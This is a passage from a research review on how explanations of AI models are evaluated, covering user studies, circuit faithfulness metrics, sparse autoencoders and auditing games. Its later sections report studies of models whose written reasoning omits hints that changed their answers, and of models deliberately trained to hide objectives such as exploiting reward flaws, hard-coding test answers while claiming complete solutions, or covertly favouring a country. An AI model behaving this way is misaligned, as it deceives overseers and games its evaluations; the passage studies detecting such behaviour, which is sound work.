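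Explanations did not significantly improve overall accuracy on any task. On beer reviews, people were right 89% of the time with the confidence score alone and 88% of the time when the AI also highlighted the words that supported its recommendation. Explaining the recommended answer tended to raise accuracy when the AI was right, but it lowered accuracy on the beer reviews and the LSAT when the AI was wrong.

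On book reviews, however, the explanation raised participants' accuracy by 5% when the AI was wrong. Bansal and colleagues suggest that these mistakes were easy to spot, so participants learned to rely on the AI less. Explanations therefore do not always produce overreliance, and people may resist them when they can judge the answer for themselves.

The LSAT explanations are especially relevant to faithfulness because they had nothing to do with how the AI chose its answer. No automatic method produced reasonable explanations, so one of the researchers prepared a short argument for each option with the help of a test-preparation book. When the AI chose a wrong option, participants read a well-written argument for it, and their accuracy fell.

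Overall accuracy is a poor way to detect this kind of harm. If an AI is right 84% of the time, a 1-point gain in accuracy where it is right cancels out a 5.25-point loss where it is wrong (0.84 × 1 = 0.16 × 5.25).

### When simplified tasks and opinions mislead

*Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading* (Buçinca, Lin and colleagues, 2020) compared a simplified task with a real decision, using the same 24 photographs of meals. A simulated AI judged whether fat made up more than a certain share of the nutrients on each plate, and the researchers made it answer wrongly for six of them. It explained its answers with either photographs of similar meals or a list of the ingredients it had recognised. Participants could sometimes see the mistake in the explanation, for example when the AI mistook churros with chocolate for sweet potato fries.

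In the simplified task, 183 people predicted the AI's answer. They were right 64% of the time with either kind of explanation, and 62% preferred the AI that showed photographs. Explanations helped in the real task, where 102 other people judged the fat content themselves. They were right 46% of the time without the AI, 68% with only its recommendation and 74% when it also gave an explanation.

When the AI was wrong in the real task, people still answered correctly 63% of the time if its explanation used photographs, and 48% if it listed ingredients. Yet 63% of them preferred the AI that listed ingredients, and 65% trusted it more. Forward simulation had shown no difference between the two kinds of explanation.

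Buçinca and colleagues think the tasks gave different results because predicting the AI's output forces people to study its explanation, whereas people making a decision can skip it. Eleven more participants made the real decisions while thinking aloud, and eight preferred the photographs, as people had in the simplified task. Talking about the explanations may have made them pay more attention.

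This weakens the case for human-grounded evaluation. A simplified task can show whether people are able to use an explanation when they try, but it may not show whether they will check it when they have other work to do. Here the simplified task failed to predict how people handled the AI's mistakes, and bad explanations do most of their harm when the AI is wrong. However, the experiment covers only one kind of decision, and the two kinds of explanation led to similar overall accuracy in the real task too.

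### Written reasoning that omits the real cause

A language model's written reasoning is harder to check by eye than a heat map, because it reads like an argument from someone who has thought about the question. Researchers test it by asking the model a multiple-choice question, then asking it again with a hint, such as a remark that a professor believes the answer is C. If the model switches from B to C, the hint probably caused the change, so a faithful explanation of the second answer would mention the professor rather than argue for C entirely from the facts of the question.

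*Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), by Chen, Benton and colleagues at Anthropic, applied this test to models that write out long reasoning before they answer. It measured how often the reasoning mentioned a hint that had changed the answer. Averaged over six kinds of hint, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint 25% of the time and DeepSeek R1 39%. Reasoning that left out the hint was longer on average than reasoning that mentioned it, so length and detail are not signs of honesty. Newer models have replaced both, and these percentages may not apply to them.

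The hint test detects one kind of unfaithfulness, the omission of a cause that the researchers planted. It does not show that the rest of the reasoning is false, so it is consistent with Mayne and colleagues' finding that models' explanations help predict their answers. A model might accurately describe how it used a patient's blood pressure and still leave out the doctor's remark that changed its answer. A reader who sees only the text cannot tell when this has happened.

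### What a better human study can and cannot catch

Researchers found many of these failures by testing people. A deletion test could not have shown that data scientists explain away a jump in a chart, or that people prefer the explanation that hides more mistakes. The results therefore count against studies that ask people what they think of an explanation and studies that include only cases where the model is right, but not against human studies in general.

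A good study can count misplaced trust as a failure. Suppose the travel website's moderators review verdicts, some of them wrong, and a randomly chosen half of the explanations are false. The experimenter can then compare how often moderators accept wrong verdicts when the explanation is true and when it is false. If the rates are the same, the moderators are not using the explanations to catch errors. As with a placebo arm, the experimenter needs to know only enough about the model to produce explanations that are certainly false.

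The result still depends on the mix of cases. Buçinca and colleagues' figures can be used to work out overall accuracy for an AI that makes more or fewer mistakes, on the assumption that people would behave in the same way:

| Share of the AI's answers that are wrong | Accuracy with photographs | Accuracy with ingredient lists |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 77.3% | 79.4% |
| 25% (as in the experiment) | 74.3% | 72.8% |
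| 50% | 70.5% | 64.5% |

When the AI makes few mistakes, the ingredient lists score higher overall, because people did slightly better with them when the AI was right (81% against 78%, not a significant difference). A study with realistic cases could therefore favour the explanation that leads people to miss more of the AI's mistakes. Including more AI mistakes makes the study more sensitive, but it may also change how people behave, as the artificial fraud rate may have done in the study by Jesus and colleagues. Reporting accuracy separately for the AI's right and wrong answers avoids part of the problem, and so does weighting each error by how serious it is.

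Neither solution helps when the test cases never expose the falsehood. The explanation that left out race agreed with the bail model on 98.2% of defendants, so a study of 100 ordinary cases would contain about two in which believing the explanation led to a wrong prediction. To expose the omission, researchers would need pairs of defendants who differ only in race. They would have to suspect that the model uses race before they could build those pairs, just as the people who used TCAV needed a warning before they rejected the faulty dog classifier.

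## Does a passed intervention test show that an explanation is right?

A persuasive explanation has no advantage in an intervention test, because the result depends on how the model behaves. The 26 attention heads that Wang and colleagues found in GPT-2 small did well in such a test, reproducing 87% of the model's preference for the right name. That score does not establish that the model picks names the way they describe, because it depends on how they ran the test and other explanations might score equally well. An intervention can also create the effect that it seems to reveal, and it does not test whether researchers' description of a component is accurate.

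### One circuit with many scores

Researchers test a circuit by switching off the rest of the model, which they can do in many ways. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* (Miller, Chughtai and Saunders, 2024) compares seven published studies and finds that no two used the same method. Some researchers switched off whole components and others cut single connections. They replaced activations with either averages or activations from another run of the model, at every word or only at certain positions.

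Miller and colleagues then retested the indirect-object circuit, which Wang and colleagues had described as a set of connections but tested by switching off whole heads. When Miller and colleagues instead cut connections at the positions the circuit specifies, the median score rose well above 100%, so the circuit typically preferred the right name more strongly than the full model did. Scores were lower when they replaced activations with ones from another prompt rather than with averages, or when they switched heads off at every position. Some combinations of these choices gave scores below 0%, which means the circuit preferred the wrong name.

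A circuit's score even depends on whether researchers average across sentences before or after calculating the percentage. Suppose the model's logit difference is 4 on one sentence and 1 on another, and the circuit's is 2 on both. Averaging first gives 2 ÷ 2.5, or 80%. Calculating a percentage for each sentence and then averaging gives (50% + 200%) ÷ 2, or 125%. Both averages hide how far the circuit is from the model on each sentence. Wang and colleagues averaged first, and the other order gives their circuit a substantially higher score. Their circuit's scores also varied widely between sentences, and a few reached tens of thousands of percent, presumably where the model's own logit difference was close to zero.

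Some of these choices have a right answer. Researchers who describe a circuit as a set of connections should test it by cutting connections. Other choices depend on what the circuit is meant to explain. Setting activations to zero removes any sign that the sentence calls for a name, so the circuit has to include the parts that supply this information. Replacing activations with their averages over similar sentences preserves it, so the circuit only has to choose between the names. Miller and colleagues conclude that the ablation method partly defines the task. Two researchers using different methods could therefore find different circuits for the same sentences and both be right.

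Miller and colleagues illustrate this with a tiny transformer that engineers had compiled from a written program, so its true circuit is known. One of the model's connections carried only information about word positions. Replacing its activations with zeros destroyed this information, so by that method the connection belonged to the circuit. Replacing them with activations from another prompt left the information intact, because the positions are the same in every prompt, so by that method the connection did not belong. Once the researchers used the same ablation method for the search and the reference circuit, three automated searches recovered the circuit perfectly.

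### Stricter tests of published circuits

Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, devised three pass-or-fail tests:

- Equivalence: on a random input, the circuit should be about as likely to do better than the full model as to do worse. They accepted anything between 40% and 60%.
- Independence: once the circuit is gone, the performance of the rest of the model on an input should be statistically unrelated to the full model's performance on it.
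- Minimality: cutting any connection in the circuit should matter more than cutting most connections that the researchers had added at random.

They applied these tests to two compiled circuits and four that researchers had found in trained models.

| Circuit | Equivalence | Independence | Minimality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two compiled circuits | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Induction (continuing a repeated sequence) | Fail | Pass | Pass |
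| Docstring (naming the next variable in a code comment) | Fail | Fail | Pass |
| Indirect object | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| Greater-than (completing a later year) | Fail | Fail | Fail |

A circuit that fails the equivalence test may still be informative, because the test counts how often the circuit outscores the model, not by how much. A circuit that achieved 99% of the model's score on every input would fail, while one whose score varied between 0% and 200% of the model's could pass. The indirect-object and greater-than circuits were also significantly more faithful than random circuits 90% the size of the whole model. But both contained unnecessary parts, since Shi and colleagues could cut about 20% of the connections in the indirect-object circuit and about half of those in the greater-than circuit with little effect on faithfulness.

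Passing the first two tests is weaker evidence than it appears, because a circuit passes whenever the test detects no difference or dependence, and this can also happen when there are too few data. Shi and colleagues did not measure how often their tests miss a real fault.

The inputs used in the search also affect which circuit researchers find. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) studied how five language models copy a sequence. After reading A B C D, some other words and then A B C again, a model should predict D. In each model, the researchers searched for circuits three times with words from each of four frequency levels and three times with a mixture, which produced 75 circuits in total. The circuits differed between levels, and those for rare words were larger. Someone who compared only the circuits' structure might have concluded that the models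 have a separate mechanism for copying rare words.

Further tests did not support that conclusion. Connections that appeared only in the circuits for one level also helped with words from the other levels. In the four larger models, a core that most levels shared achieved at least 99% of the circuits' performance. Repeated searches at a single level also produced different circuits. Bayat Makou and colleagues think that many connections can stand in for one another, and that small differences in the inputs determine which ones the search keeps. Their tests can detect separate mechanisms, as they did in small models that used different components to follow two different rules.

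They also compared two ways of testing the same circuit. Accuracy was up to 85 percentage points higher when they kept every outgoing connection from the circuit's components than when they kept only the connections that the search had selected. But for the indirect-object circuit, the test of single connections gave the higher scores, so researchers cannot apply a standard correction to compare results from the two kinds of test.

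### Thousands of explanations for one small network

The circuits that Bayat Makou and colleagues found seem to be versions of one mechanism. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025) reports explanations of a much smaller network that contradict each other. The network computes "exclusive or", which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. One algorithm for this checks that at least one input is 1 and that they are not both 1. Another checks whether the first is 1 and the second 0, or the other way round.

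The network had two hidden layers of three neurons each, so the researchers could try every possible circuit. They found 85 that always gave the right output on their own. For each of these, they found an average of 536 ways to interpret its neurons as logic gates that fitted the activations. They also started with two candidate algorithms and searched for neurons that matched the algorithms' intermediate values in every interchange intervention. They found 159 perfect matches, including some for each algorithm.

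Most of these explanations are incompatible because they attribute different steps to the network or locate the same step in different neurons. As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000. Training a network on up to four tasks at once reduced the number, perhaps because the network had less spare capacity.

Exclusive or has only four combinations of inputs, so a test has few chances to tell explanations apart. Méloux and colleagues acknowledge that large language models may behave differently, but they also found 3,209 working circuits in the last few layers of a larger network that distinguishes handwritten zeros from ones. Bayat Makou and colleagues show that circuits also vary in models with up to 1.4 billion parameters, but they do not show that these circuits imply different algorithms.

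Méloux and colleagues also discuss whether an explanation has to be unique. Physicists use both the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations of classical mechanics, which make the same predictions. Someone who only wants to predict or control a network could likewise accept any explanation that lets them do so. But explanations that agree on every test so far may disagree on the next one. If an engineer deletes one circuit to remove a dangerous ability, the model could still have that ability because another circuit also supports it.

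In these experiments, choosing the simplest explanation did not narrow the candidates to one. Méloux and colleagues suggest stricter criteria that would require an explanation to account for all of the network's internal states and justify each component it leaves out. Wang and colleagues' completeness test has a similar purpose, and their own circuit did badly on its hardest version.

Researchers who use sparse autoencoders (SAEs) face a related problem before they intervene on anything. Two SAEs trained on the same activations from different random starting points may learn different features. Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Should Prioritize Feature Consistency in SAEs*, cite work in which the overlap was as low as 30%, but they argue that consistency depends on the SAE's design. With an SAE that keeps only a fixed number of the strongest features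 for each input, the average similarity between matched features reached about 0.80, where 1 means identical. Consistent features make results easier to replicate, but two training runs can produce the same error.

### Matching an algorithm to an untrained network

Interchange interventions are easiest to interpret when one group of neurons stores one value. Networks often spread a value over many neurons that also carry other information, so researchers convert the activations into new coordinates first:

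1. They train a reversible function, called an alignment map, to convert the activations.
2. They take the coordinates that supposedly hold the value and replace them with the same coordinates from another input.
3. They convert the result back into activations and let the network finish its computation.

The map is usually linear, for example a rotation. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) prove that if the map can be any reversible function, any algorithm for a task matches any network that solves the task, under assumptions they consider reasonable. The most important assumptions are that different inputs always produce different activations in every layer, and that every layer has some activations that would lead to each possible output.

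The first assumption lets a flexible map identify the input from the activations and compute the algorithm's intermediate value itself. The second lets it convert the swapped coordinates into activations that make the network give the required answer. The map then performs the computation that the explanation attributes to the network. Sutter and colleagues call the map in their proof a form of extreme overfitting, because it requires perfect information about the network and its activations.

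The theorem covers only networks that solve the task, but the researchers also experimented on networks that do not. They tested a simple algorithm for indirect-object sentences on untrained language models, whose weights were random. The algorithm records the order of the names and uses it to choose one. With a flexible map, the untrained models gave the answer that the algorithm predicts in 100% of swaps. The researchers used sentences they had held back from the map's training, so memorising individual sentences cannot explain the result.

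Requiring a simple, linear map would have prevented this false match, because linear maps came close to a perfect score only in a fully trained model. But the requirement assumes that networks encode information linearly, and Sutter and colleagues cite evidence that networks encode some information in other ways. A linear map could then fail to find a value that the network does use, and researchers would reject a correct explanation. With a more flexible map, they might accept a false one. Sutter and colleagues see no principled way to choose how complex the map may be.

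The same difficulty arose earlier with the small classifiers that researchers used to read information from activations, because a powerful classifier can learn the task by itself. Researchers responded by measuring how much a classifier could memorise, among other proposals, but never agreed on a solution. An untrained network is still a useful control because, like a random circuit, it shows how good a score the method can produce when there is nothing to find.

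### A patch that opens an unused pathway

*Is This the Subspace You Are Looking For?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) describes how even a linear intervention can mislead when researchers patch a direction (a particular combination of neurons) instead of whole neurons.

A hypothetical model names the city where a landmark stands. It contains two neurons, A and B, but gets its answer from others. Neuron A is 1 for landmarks in Paris and −1 for landmarks in Rome, but no later part of the model uses it, so patching it has no effect. Neuron B would push the answer towards Paris if it were positive, but it is 0 on every prompt, so patching it from one run into another also has no effect.

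Now suppose a researcher patches the direction in which A and B rise together. The position of an activation along this direction is (A + B) ÷ 2, which is −0.5 for the Rome prompt and 0.5 for the Paris prompt. To move the Rome prompt to 0.5, the patch has to add 1 to both neurons:

(A, B) = (−1, 0) + (1, 1) = (0, 1)

Neuron B is now 1, a value it never takes on a real prompt, and the answer shifts towards Paris. A has no influence on the answer, and B carries no information about the city, but the researcher might wrongly conclude from the shift that the model stores the city in this direction. Makelov and colleagues call this an interpretability illusion, and B is an example of what they call a dormant pathway. They report cases in real language models, including one in the indirect-object task. One way to check for the illusion is to remove the part of the direction that later components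 cannot read and see whether the effect remains. In the example, this leaves only B, so the effect disappears.

In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) argue that the definition of an illusion is too broad because some intuitive and desirable explanations also meet it. They attribute the cases in real models to how Makelov and colleagues trained and evaluated their directions. According to Méloux and colleagues, Wu and colleagues also defend the method on practical grounds, since researchers can still use its explanations to predict and manipulate the model.

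Méloux and colleagues consider the dispute resolved once researchers state the purpose of an explanation. This helps someone who wants to control the model, because they can use neuron B whether or not the model does. But someone who wants to know how the model normally finds the city still has to check that the patched activations resemble ones that occur on real prompts. Otherwise, a successful patch is not good evidence.

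### Finding a fact and changing it

Meng and colleagues supported their causal tracing results by editing facts in much the same layers. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) compared tracing and editing on individual facts. If tracing finds where the model stores a fact, edits should work best in the layers where tracing shows the largest effect.

Hase and colleagues found almost no relationship between the tracing results and whether an edit succeeded. The choice of layer had a large effect on success, but the tracing results were not useful for choosing one. The researchers could rewrite facts in layers far from those that tracing had identified. Across several variants of the editing task, tracing added little to predictions of success based on the layer alone.

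Both results can be right. Restoring an activation shows that it carried enough information to bring back the answer on that prompt. Editing changes the model's weights, and an edit in one layer can override information that comes from another. So tracing may locate the information correctly and still be a poor guide to which layer to edit. For the same reason, a successful edit is weak evidence that the model had stored the fact in that layer, which undermines the support Meng and colleagues drew from their edits.

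### Testing the description of a component

Suppose strengthening a feature labelled "Golden Gate Bridge" makes a chatbot talk about the bridge. The intervention shows that the feature affects what the chatbot writes, but the label could still be wrong, because the feature might also respond to other bridges or to San Francisco in general.

Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023) at OpenAI present an automated test of such labels in *Language models can explain neurons in language models*. GPT-4 reads passages that activate a neuron and writes a description of what they have in common. It then uses only that description to predict how strongly the neuron will respond to each word of other passages. The score measures how well the predictions match the real activations. This is forward simulation with a language model as the participant and a neuron in place of the whole model. Tian, Tian and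 Hu (2025) report in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity* that the method has become standard for neurons and SAE features.

Bills and colleagues described all 307,200 neurons in the MLP layers of GPT-2 XL, and just over 1,000 of the descriptions scored at least 0.8. A high score shows only that the description predicts when the neuron is active, and the neuron may not influence the model's answers.

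Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023) tested both claims in *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, using descriptions from that project. They first checked whether a neuron responds to all the text that fits its description and to no other text. They then checked whether swapping the neuron's activation changes how the model handles the concept. Even the descriptions with the best scores had high error rates on the first test, and the neurons had little or no causal effect in the second. A single neuron may be too small a unit for the second test, since swapping it could have little effect if the model spreads the concept over many neurons.

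SAE features are meant to avoid this problem, but a feature's activity can still be a poor guide to its effect. Guo, Li and Chen (2026), in *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*, studied scores that rank features by how closely their activity is associated with a behaviour. In one example, a model assigned "Turkish" a probability of 0.349 as the completion of "In Turkey, people commonly speak". Switching off the top-ranked feature hardly changed this probability. Switching off the 23rd-ranked feature raised it to 0.403, although doing so altered the activations much less than switching off the top-ranked one. Guo and colleagues chose this example after seeing their results, but it illustrates a pattern they also found across four pairs of models and SAEs.

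They prove that such scores cannot in general determine the effect of an intervention. Ordinary prompts vary the activations only in certain directions, and an intervention may push them in another. Two models could behave identically on every ordinary prompt and still respond differently to that push. Predicting the response requires information from inside the model, namely how sensitive its output is to a small change in each activation:

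predicted effect = change in activations × sensitivity of the output to them

When ablating a single feature had some effect, this formula correctly predicted whether the output would rise or fall in 91% to 97% of cases. Predictions based on the association between activity and output were correct in only 17% to 35%. These rates are probably below 50% because this method sometimes predicts no change, for example when a feature is active only at words the method does not examine. Features that Guo and colleagues selected by the formula also had larger effects on new prompts than features they selected by association. The formula is an approximation that works best for small changes, and it predicts what a feature does without explaining what the feature represents.

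### Where people return to the test

A label such as "watermelon" implies that the feature will respond to new sentences about watermelons. Tian and colleagues tested this without using labels. They gave a language model passages that activate a feature, had it write ten similar ones, and counted how many of those also activated the feature. Of 1,347 features that an automated test had scored as highly interpretable, 82 responded to half or fewer of the new passages. That is 6%, but the researchers had already excluded most of the features they sampled, including rare ones. Average performance was also worse in SAEs with more features.

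A feature's failure to respond to new passages counts against it only if those passages resemble the originals. Tian and colleagues asked human raters to judge the resemblance without telling them where each passage came from. The raters found 79% of the generated passages that failed to activate a feature to be indistinguishable from the examples, compared with 83% of passages that did activate it. They rated every passage from an unrelated feature as weakly related or unrelated. The case for trusting the automatic score therefore depends on people's judgement of similarity.

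People can also take the language model's place and predict how a unit will respond. Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021) tested this in *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?* Participants saw a photograph with a square covering one of two places, and judged which position would change the activation of one unit in an image classifier more. They were right 68% of the time after studying synthetic images that researchers had optimised to activate the unit, 66% to 67% after studying other kinds of image that strongly activate it, such as ordinary photographs, and 60% with no images. The synthetic images are supposed to isolate what a unit responds to, but they were hardly more helpful than photographs.

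*Scale Alone Does Not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel, 2023) used a related prediction task to compare nine image models. Participants found none of the newer models easier to interpret than GoogLeNet, from 2014. These studies apply the human standard to a claim about a model's internal parts.

Human judgement also enters circuit research whenever someone turns a description into a prediction. Barez and colleagues report recent calls for interpretability researchers to make claims that others can falsify and reproduce. The label "name mover" does not meet that standard until someone specifies what such a head should do. Wang and colleagues specified that it should copy the names it reads, and the heads they labelled nearly always did. That result supports their precise claim, but readers of the paper may take "name mover" to mean something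 broader. Researchers could test this by giving people the label and asking them to predict the results of new interventions. Another group could make the same predictions with a label from a different head, as a placebo.

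## Can success on a practical task serve as a common standard?

Knowing what an attention head does has little practical value unless it helps someone repair a model, catch a fault or make a better decision. User studies of explanations already measure such benefits. In 2017, Doshi-Velez and Kim regarded tests on real tasks as strong evidence. Some researchers who study models' internals now want to judge their own work this way. If both groups did so, they could compare a heat map, a circuit and a written explanation by how much each helped.

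### Judging research by the actions it allows

*Interpretability Can Be Actionable* (Orgad, Barez et al., 2026) defines research on a model's workings as actionable if its findings guide someone towards a goal outside interpretability research, such as a safer or more accurate model. The person must do something they would not otherwise have done, so the definition, like that of utility, includes a comparison.

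Orgad and colleagues rate research on two scales. Concreteness is how precisely researchers describe an action based on their work, from a remark that it "could inform safety research" to exact instructions. Validation is how well they have shown that the action works. Orgad and colleagues place the indirect-object circuit low on both scales, as groundwork for later research, and methods for editing facts in a model high on both.

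Orgad and colleagues also object to comparing interpretability methods only with each other. Suppose strengthening a feature makes a chatbot refuse 90% of dangerous requests, and a rival interpretability method makes it refuse 80%. If adding one sentence to the chatbot's instructions makes it refuse 95%, neither method is worth using for this purpose. They therefore want interpretability methods compared with prompting and fine-tuning (further training on examples). They keep intervention tests among their criteria and ask for human studies when an explanation is meant for users.

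Google DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability team has reorganised its research along similar lines. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (December 2025) describes the team's move away from ambitious reverse engineering and towards problems that matter for making advanced AI safe. The team measures progress on proxy tasks, which stand in for those problems and which, according to Nanda's *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, researchers can test on today's models. The team advises researchers to try the simplest methods first, such as prompting or reading a model's written reasoning, and to develop new ones only when those fail.

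### An explanation as information for a decision

*Explanations are a Means to an End* (Guo, Ustun and Hullman, 2025) expresses the practical standard mathematically as a decision problem, which has an unknown state of the world (whether a hotel review is fake), a set of actions (flag it or leave it) and a score for each combination of state and action. Everything the person sees before acting is a signal, including the review, the model's verdict and the explanation.

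Their yardstick is an ideal decision-maker who knows how often each signal occurs with each state. She works out the probability of each state from the signal and takes the action with the highest expected score. If R is her average score when she sees the information in brackets, the three main quantities are:

theoretic value = R(input) − R(nothing)

human-complementary value = R(input) − R(people's decisions without the explanation)

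behavioural value = people's score with the explanation − people's score without it

The first two quantities do not depend on the explanation, so researchers can check whether a task leaves room for improvement before they design an explanation for it. A program computes the explanation from the input and the model's output, so the explanation gives the ideal decision-maker no information that she could not work out from them herself. It can help only someone who falls short of the ideal, for example by pointing out a phrase that a hurried moderator would have missed.

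In the second quantity, R(people's decisions) can differ from people's accuracy because the ideal decision-maker sees what people decided and knows how reliable they are. If people are wrong 80% of the time, she can reverse their answers and be right 80% of the time.

Suppose half the reviews on the travel website are fake, and moderators without explanations judge 60% of reviews correctly, doing equally well on real and fake ones. An ideal reader of the text would be right 90% of the time, and guessing would be right 50% of the time. The theoretic value is the 40-point gap between the ideal reader and guessing, and the human-complementary value is the 30-point gap between the ideal reader and the moderators. If an explanation raises the moderators' accuracy to 66%, its behavioural value is 6 points, a fifth of the improvement available. Without the theoretic and human-complementary values,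 we couldn't tell whether those 6 points reflected a weak explanation or a task with little room for improvement.

The researchers can also calculate how much the explanation reveals by itself. Suppose the ideal decision-maker, without reading the reviews, would be right 60% of the time from the moderators' decisions alone and 72% of the time if she also saw the highlighted words. The words would then add 12 percentage points.

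### Two old experiments and a simulated audit

Guo, Ustun and Hullman applied these measures to an experiment on fake hotel reviews by Lai and Tan. Heat maps raised people's accuracy by 10 points (95% confidence interval of 7 to 13) and similar reviews raised it by 8 (4 to 11). But heat maps that highlighted random words also raised it by 7 (3 to 10). The choice of which words to highlight may therefore account for only about 3 of the 10 points.

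Guo, Ustun and Hullman also reanalysed the beer and book reviews from the study by Bansal, Wu and colleagues. Compared with showing only the AI's confidence, the explanations changed accuracy by between −2 points and +1 point. Nearly all the explanations contained almost no information beyond what people's decisions already reflected. Guo, Ustun and Hullman say their framework would have predicted this failure. That claim is too strong, because by their own account an explanation can also help people extract information from the input. For example, randomly highlighted words presumably reveal little about whether a review is fake, yet they helped people with the hotel reviews.

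The estimates of the ideal score also need caution, because they depend on how similar texts are grouped. Hardly any two reviews are the same, so a decision-maker could appear perfect by memorising the answer to each one. Guo, Ustun and Hullman group similar texts together to prevent this. On the hotel reviews, people's decisions without explanations scored about 10 points above guessing, about a fifth of the theoretic value. The theoretic value would then be about 50 points, and the ideal reader would almost never be wrong. That seems optimistic, given that the AI in another experiment on fake hotel reviews was only 73% accurate.

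Their third case concerns a model's internals. They trained one small language model on toxic comments and another on non-toxic comments. The task was to decide which model had produced a piece of text, with or without descriptions of the most important features from a sparse autoencoder (SAE). Three features contained nearly all the information needed for the decision, but most of it went unused. Descriptions of one or two features did not improve accuracy, while three improved it by 2 points and five by 4.

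A language model, Qwen3-14B, made the decisions in this case, so the result is not direct evidence about people. The prompts with and without features were also worded differently, which could account for part of such a small effect. The case is useful mainly because it shows that the same calculation works for a heat map and for internal features. An unfaithful explanation can still be valuable when the unknown state is a fact about the world, such as whether a review is fake, but when it is a fact about the model, such as what data it learned from, the explanation has to contain some true information about the model.

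### Looking for a model's hidden behaviour

In an auditing game, researchers secretly train a behaviour into a model, and investigators try to find it. Marks and colleagues ran a game in 2025 with four human teams. The model's hidden objective was to exploit flaws in how its training scored it, and the researchers had also trained it to conceal this. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four teams succeeded.

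The game was a realistic test of whether people can find something hidden in a model, but four teams are too few to compare the tools they used, and a team can't play again once it knows the answer. Marks later noted that semantic search, which finds passages by meaning, was a good baseline in the game, so the investigators may not have needed to look inside the model to succeed.

To make such tests repeatable, Sheshadri and colleagues replaced the human teams with an AI agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5. They built 56 models by training each of 14 behaviours into a language model in four ways. One behaviour was subtly favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions. Another was passing programming tests by writing in the expected answers and presenting this as a complete solution. The agent could always chat with the model, and in most runs it also had one extra tool. It then made ten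 guesses about the trained behaviour, and another language model judged whether any was right. The agent investigated each model 16 times with each tool.

With chat alone, the agent succeeded in 35.5% of runs. This rose to 58.0% with the best tool, which used a second language model to write many different passages for the target model to continue. Two similar tools reached 53.2% and 51.6%. None of the three tools examines activations.

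Tools that examine or change activations gave mixed results. They raised the agent's average success from 40.2% to 46.9% on one group of models, which had learned their behaviour from written descriptions and had the weaker training against admitting it. On models with the stronger training, the agent did 3.5 to 3.8 points worse with these tools than with chat alone. Steering activations towards honesty lowered overall success to 22.3%, because the models often reported faults they did not have and the agent followed these false leads.

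SAE features did help in one case, a model that criticised proposals to regulate AI and was among the easiest to audit. With chat alone, the agent identified this behaviour in only 1 of 16 runs. It succeeded in 8 with SAE features, because features related to regulation and criticism of government prompted it to ask about AI policy. But two of the tools that never examine activations led to 15 successes.

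In other cases the agent missed the right answer even though the features pointed to it. For the model that cheated on programming tests, the SAE showed features for the input and output formats of competitive programming problems, but the agent asked general questions about puzzles and code and never tested for cheating. Sheshadri and colleagues call this the tool-to-agent gap. The problem would not have shown up in a measure of how well the features described the model. They suggest that the gap may narrow as agents improve, and a human expert might also have recognised the clue.

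### Simple methods that beat sparse autoencoders

In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested whether features from sparse autoencoders (SAEs) help detect harmful intent in users' messages when those messages differ from the training examples. The features did worse than linear probes, which are simple classifiers trained directly on the model's activations. Partly because of this result, the team gave SAE research a lower priority.

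Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, tested the same idea on 113 classification tasks, such as deciding whether a headline had appeared on a front page. For most of the comparison, they imagined a practitioner who tries five standard methods on one part of the data and uses the best one on another part. They then added classifiers based on sparse autoencoders (SAEs) to the practitioner's options and checked whether the final result improved. This avoids crediting SAEs with wins that nobody could have predicted.

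With plenty of balanced data, the practitioner chose an SAE classifier for 14 of the 113 tasks, and average performance fell slightly. Having SAE classifiers as an option did not help when examples were scarce or the classes were very unbalanced. In separate comparisons, SAE classifiers also did worse than a standard one when some training labels were wrong or when the test data differed from the training data, such as when it was in another language.

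One common automated score measures how closely an SAE reproduces a model's activations. *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, a summary of the same research, warns that this score may be a poor proxy for performance on practical tasks. Similarly, deletion scores are only weakly related to how much heat maps help people.

Researchers disagree about what these failures show. Marks argues that even a perfect SAE, which would split a model's activations into understandable concepts with nothing missing, might not produce classifiers that do much better on new kinds of data. He thinks that losing to a simple method mostly shows that the task did not need interpretability. One of the DeepMind researchers replied that a large gap in performance suggests the SAE did not find the right concept. He added that the team had also considered failures on other tasks and known faults in SAEs.

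Marks is right that a classification task does not directly test whether an SAE has found the model's concepts. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) tests SAEs on artificial data whose true features are known, and reports that they recovered only 9% of those features. Artificial data may not resemble a language model's activations, but this failure is more direct evidence against SAEs than losing to a linear probe is.

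Simple methods have also done well at steering, which means changing what a model writes. AxBench, a 2025 benchmark by Wu and colleagues, tests how well methods steer a model's text towards a given concept. According to Orgad and colleagues, prompting and fine-tuning often did better on it than interpretability methods. The question is not settled, since *Methodological disaster zone*, a Stanford web page, mentions a later paper which, judging by its title, reports that SAEs can outperform simple baselines.

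Interpretability methods have a better chance where people cannot ask the model. AlphaZero, for example, is a program that taught itself to play chess better than any human but cannot describe its strategy in words. Schut and colleagues extracted new chess concepts from its internals and grandmasters could learn them, according to Orgad and colleagues, who count this among the best validated examples of actionable research. To show that the concepts improved the grandmasters' play, an experimenter would have to compare these grandmasters with others who studied AlphaZero's moves for as long without the concepts, because practice alone might explain an improvement.

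### Success without understanding

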